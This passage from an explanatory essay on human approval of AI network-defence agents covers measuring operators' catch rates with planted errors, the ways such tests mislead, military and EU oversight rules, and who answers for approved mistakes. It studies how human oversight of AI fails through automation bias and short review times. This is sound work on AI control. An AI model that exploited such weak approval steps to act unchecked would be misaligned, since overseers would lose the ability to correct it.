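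The third row shows the performance that the earlier examples assumed for the short queue. It requires three times the first operator's d′. Telling operators to be more suspicious won't achieve this, because it mainly lowers *c*. They need evidence that separates wrong actions from correct ones, and enough time to use it. A team that shortens its queue should therefore check whether d′ improves.

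In Bono's phishing trial, seeing the agent's "harmless" verdict cut the share of phishing emails that analysts caught from 83 to 54 per cent, and the share of harmless emails they wrongly flagged from 35 to 14 per cent. Analysts' d′ fell only slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.2, but *c* rose from −0.3 to 0.5, so the verdict mostly made them more willing to let an email through. These estimates are rough because they pool many analysts.

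Estimates of d′ are uncertain too. Suppose the operators in the first two rows each faced 50 planted errors and 1,000 correct requests. The gap of 0.25 between their d′ values would have a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, so they might be equally discerning. The gap of 1.48 in *c* would have a margin of only about 0.3. A team can therefore learn from a test of this size whether its operators are too ready to approve, but it will need several hundred planted errors to detect a modest improvement in discernment.

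The formulas also assume that evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct actions. They fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so analysts commonly add half a case to each count. An audit report should give the catch rate and the false-rejection rate alongside d′ and *c*, because most readers will find the rates easier to understand.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

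Operators may learn to recognise planted errors if the requests come at the same time each night, name an unfamiliar server or contain a phrase the tester often uses. The catch rate then measures skill at spotting tests. To make the tests harder to recognise, several people should write the planted errors, base them on real requests and retire each one after a few uses. Operators can also mark any request they think is a test before they learn whether it is. If they are right much more often than chance, the team should discard the results and write better tests.

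An operator may also dismiss a strange but real request as another test. Operators should be required to answer a suspected test as they would a real request, and they should not lose credit for phoning the server's owner about it.

Planting too many errors also makes operators look better than they are. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed most of the increase to people becoming less willing to report a target (a higher *c*). In the full queue of 1,200 requests, planting twelve errors a shift would double the error rate from about 1 to 2 per cent and might make operators more alert than usual. In the short queue, planting two errors would raise the rate only from 5 to about 6.6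 per cent.

This alertness is a measurement problem, but it may also be useful. If operators check more carefully because a test might arrive, the organisation might keep planting errors permanently. It should expect the catch rate to fall if the tests stop.

Planting errors during quiet periods gives little evidence of how reviewers would perform in an emergency, but planting them during a real intrusion could delay the response. The team can suspend the tests during incidents and use busy, realistic exercises to measure performance under pressure. It should report the quiet-period and exercise results separately, because an average would hide the difference between them.

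Planting only invented errors can also make the catch rate misleading, because the agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Some planted errors should therefore repeat mistakes the agent actually made, with the names and times changed, and the team should report their catch rate separately.

Finally, a team that rewards operators only for catching planted errors will teach them to refuse requests. Operators lose nothing by refusing a good request, so *c* will fall and the catch rate will rise without any improvement in d′. Managers who want to use the results for pay or promotion should count false rejections too, but it would probably be wiser not to use them that way, because each person sees so few planted errors.

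### What the rules ask for

Most rules on human oversight were not written with a network-defence agent in mind. The best-known American text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated copy that this phrase comes from the previous version and has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

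The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but operator-supervised systems for certain kinds of local defence are exempt from that review. The directive is more specific about controls, requiring that trained operators can understand which actions they perform and which the system performs, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. A weapon also needs a new review if changes to its algorithms or operating environment take it outside the scope of its approval. A cyber team could usefully copy the rules on operator controls and new reviews.

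A military team isn't obliged to follow the directive for cyber operations, because the 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". That may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. A military team should check the current version before relying on the exclusion.

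Some analysts want the directive to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an autonomous weapon system should include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it only directs other weapons. Its examples are mostly systems that coordinate drones. The same reasoning would seem to bring an offensive cyber agent that chooses its own targets under the directive, but only if the Pentagon also removed the directive's exclusion for cyberspace.

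Other rules apply to military cyber agents in the meantime. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI, and require the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The law of war applies to cyber operations in an armed conflict. Commanders' orders and rules of engagement limit what an operator may do, and presidential policy, much of it classified, determines who can authorise an attack. NSPM-11 also called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems.

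The memorandum requires these systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. An act-and-report arrangement with a good stop control could meet that definition, so the memorandum doesn't require an approve-first arrangement. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A military team therefore can't rely on the supplier to stop the system and needs its own stop control.

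In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly put a provision into the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Even if the provision becomes law, it would not normally cover isolating a server, because it concerns only lethal force.

The international text that best fits cyber operations is the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It covers military AI in general, not only weapons. Under the declaration, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides for itself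 whether its training works.

The May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, told states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported diplomats' warnings that the two countries might prevent agreement. At the November 2026 conference, the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition.

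Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. There is no good reason to delay setting up a cyber approval step until that process produces a result.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed civilian rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover much of the audit test.

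For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important, given how little a second person helped in Skitka's experiment.

The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its coverage of civilian network defence is also limited, because safety components of critical digital infrastructure count as high-risk, but the Act's introductory recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. Article 14 may therefore not cover a hospital's or bank's defence agent, though other security and data protection laws will still apply.

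The high-risk duties are not yet in force either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.

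None of these texts sets a minimum review time or requires an organisation to measure how many wrong actions its operators catch. An organisation whose operators catch only 14 per cent could try to argue that it complied with all of them. A regulator would have a good case under Article 14 that this oversight is not effective, but would need the catch rate to make it. An organisation doesn't have that figure if it has never planted errors to test its operators.

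### Who answers for an approved mistake?

The legal texts agree that people should remain responsible for what AI systems do, but there is a long-running dispute about whether an approval step achieves this.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for keeping the human decision. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

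Ramos thinks an AI system might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports but should not have made the decision. He argues that soldiers in ground combat have to infer what people intend from context and behaviour, while a machine only compares its inputs with statistical patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as structured airspace, but the Patriot accidents are a reason to be careful even there.

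His story supports human approval more as a way to establish responsibility than as a way to catch errors. A person with every advantage Ramos could ask for still made the wrong decision, because all the evidence pointed the same way. But afterwards that person could explain what he had known and why he had acted. Dykstra makes a similar point about organisations. A colleague who signs off on a change can answer questions, testify and face sanctions, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be.

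An operator in an approval queue is often in a much weaker position than Ramos was. He commanded the patrol, knew the people reporting to him and could question them. An operator with 48 seconds and a summary has barely made a decision, so their signature probably preserves neither judgement nor responsibility.

Ben Green developed that doubt in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. On this view, an approval step that catches few errors is worse than none, because it can lead an organization to buy an agent it might otherwise have rejected.

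The best reply is that Green's criticism applies to untested oversight. His proposal would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could review both before adoption. An approval step that has passed a demanding test with planted errors meets much of that standard. Such tests also suit network defence better than many government decisions, because someone can usually find out later whether a server was under attack.

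Green's side still has a strong argument, because an organisation that has bought an agent has little reason to look for bad results and may keep citing the approval step after the catch rate has fallen. The public can't review a classified military system, so the nearest substitute for public review is probably an inspector outside the chain of command, with access to the raw test results and the power to suspend the agent's permissions.

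Another objection is that the operator may be blamed for events they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These people take the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown partly fits this pattern.

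Defenders of approval can accept all of this and still want an operator. Elish's argument is about who takes the blame, and it does not show that operators fail to prevent accidents. Removing the operator could make things worse for victims, who might then find nobody willing to take responsibility. The remedy would be to stop blaming operators for what they could not control, but a promise to do so may not hold after a serious accident, because an organisation's leaders usually have more influence over the inquiry than the operator does.

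The Cipher Brief would move much of the responsibility to the people who decide what a system may do: its developers and testers, the commanders who set its authorities and the officials who approve its use. It argues that if an operator can't verify a decision, other people have in effect already made it. An organisation should then either slow the system down until operators can genuinely review its decisions, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

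The main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel's military used in Gaza to generate lists of suspected militants. The Cipher Brief relies on reports that operators under pressure approved targets they could not properly check. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. The two accounts differ on what operators did, but in both, much of the responsibility belongs to the commanders, either for the pace they demanded or for the error rate they tolerated.

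The usual objection to moving responsibility upwards is that nobody may end up responsible. The developer blames the commander's settings, the commander blames the tester's report, and the tester never saw the conditions in which the system failed. These people also can't know what the operator may know during the operation, such as that a migration has overrun. The best answer is a written record, made before the agent starts work, in which a named person signs for each limit on the agent, the error rate they expect and the catch rate they are relying on. If the limits later prove reckless, the signature shows who accepted them.

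The audit questions suggest a fair way to divide responsibility among these people. An operator who had time, evidence, competence and authority, and approved a disastrous isolation without opening the log, should be held responsible. If the operator had only 48 seconds per request because a manager assigned two people to 1,200 requests, the manager should be held responsible. If the request omitted that the server handled all online sales, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed or accepted the form. Courts and military boards may use different rules, and several people may be at fault. But an organisation that keeps the five records can at least argue about what each person was able to do, and an operator who reported that the queue was too long will have proof.
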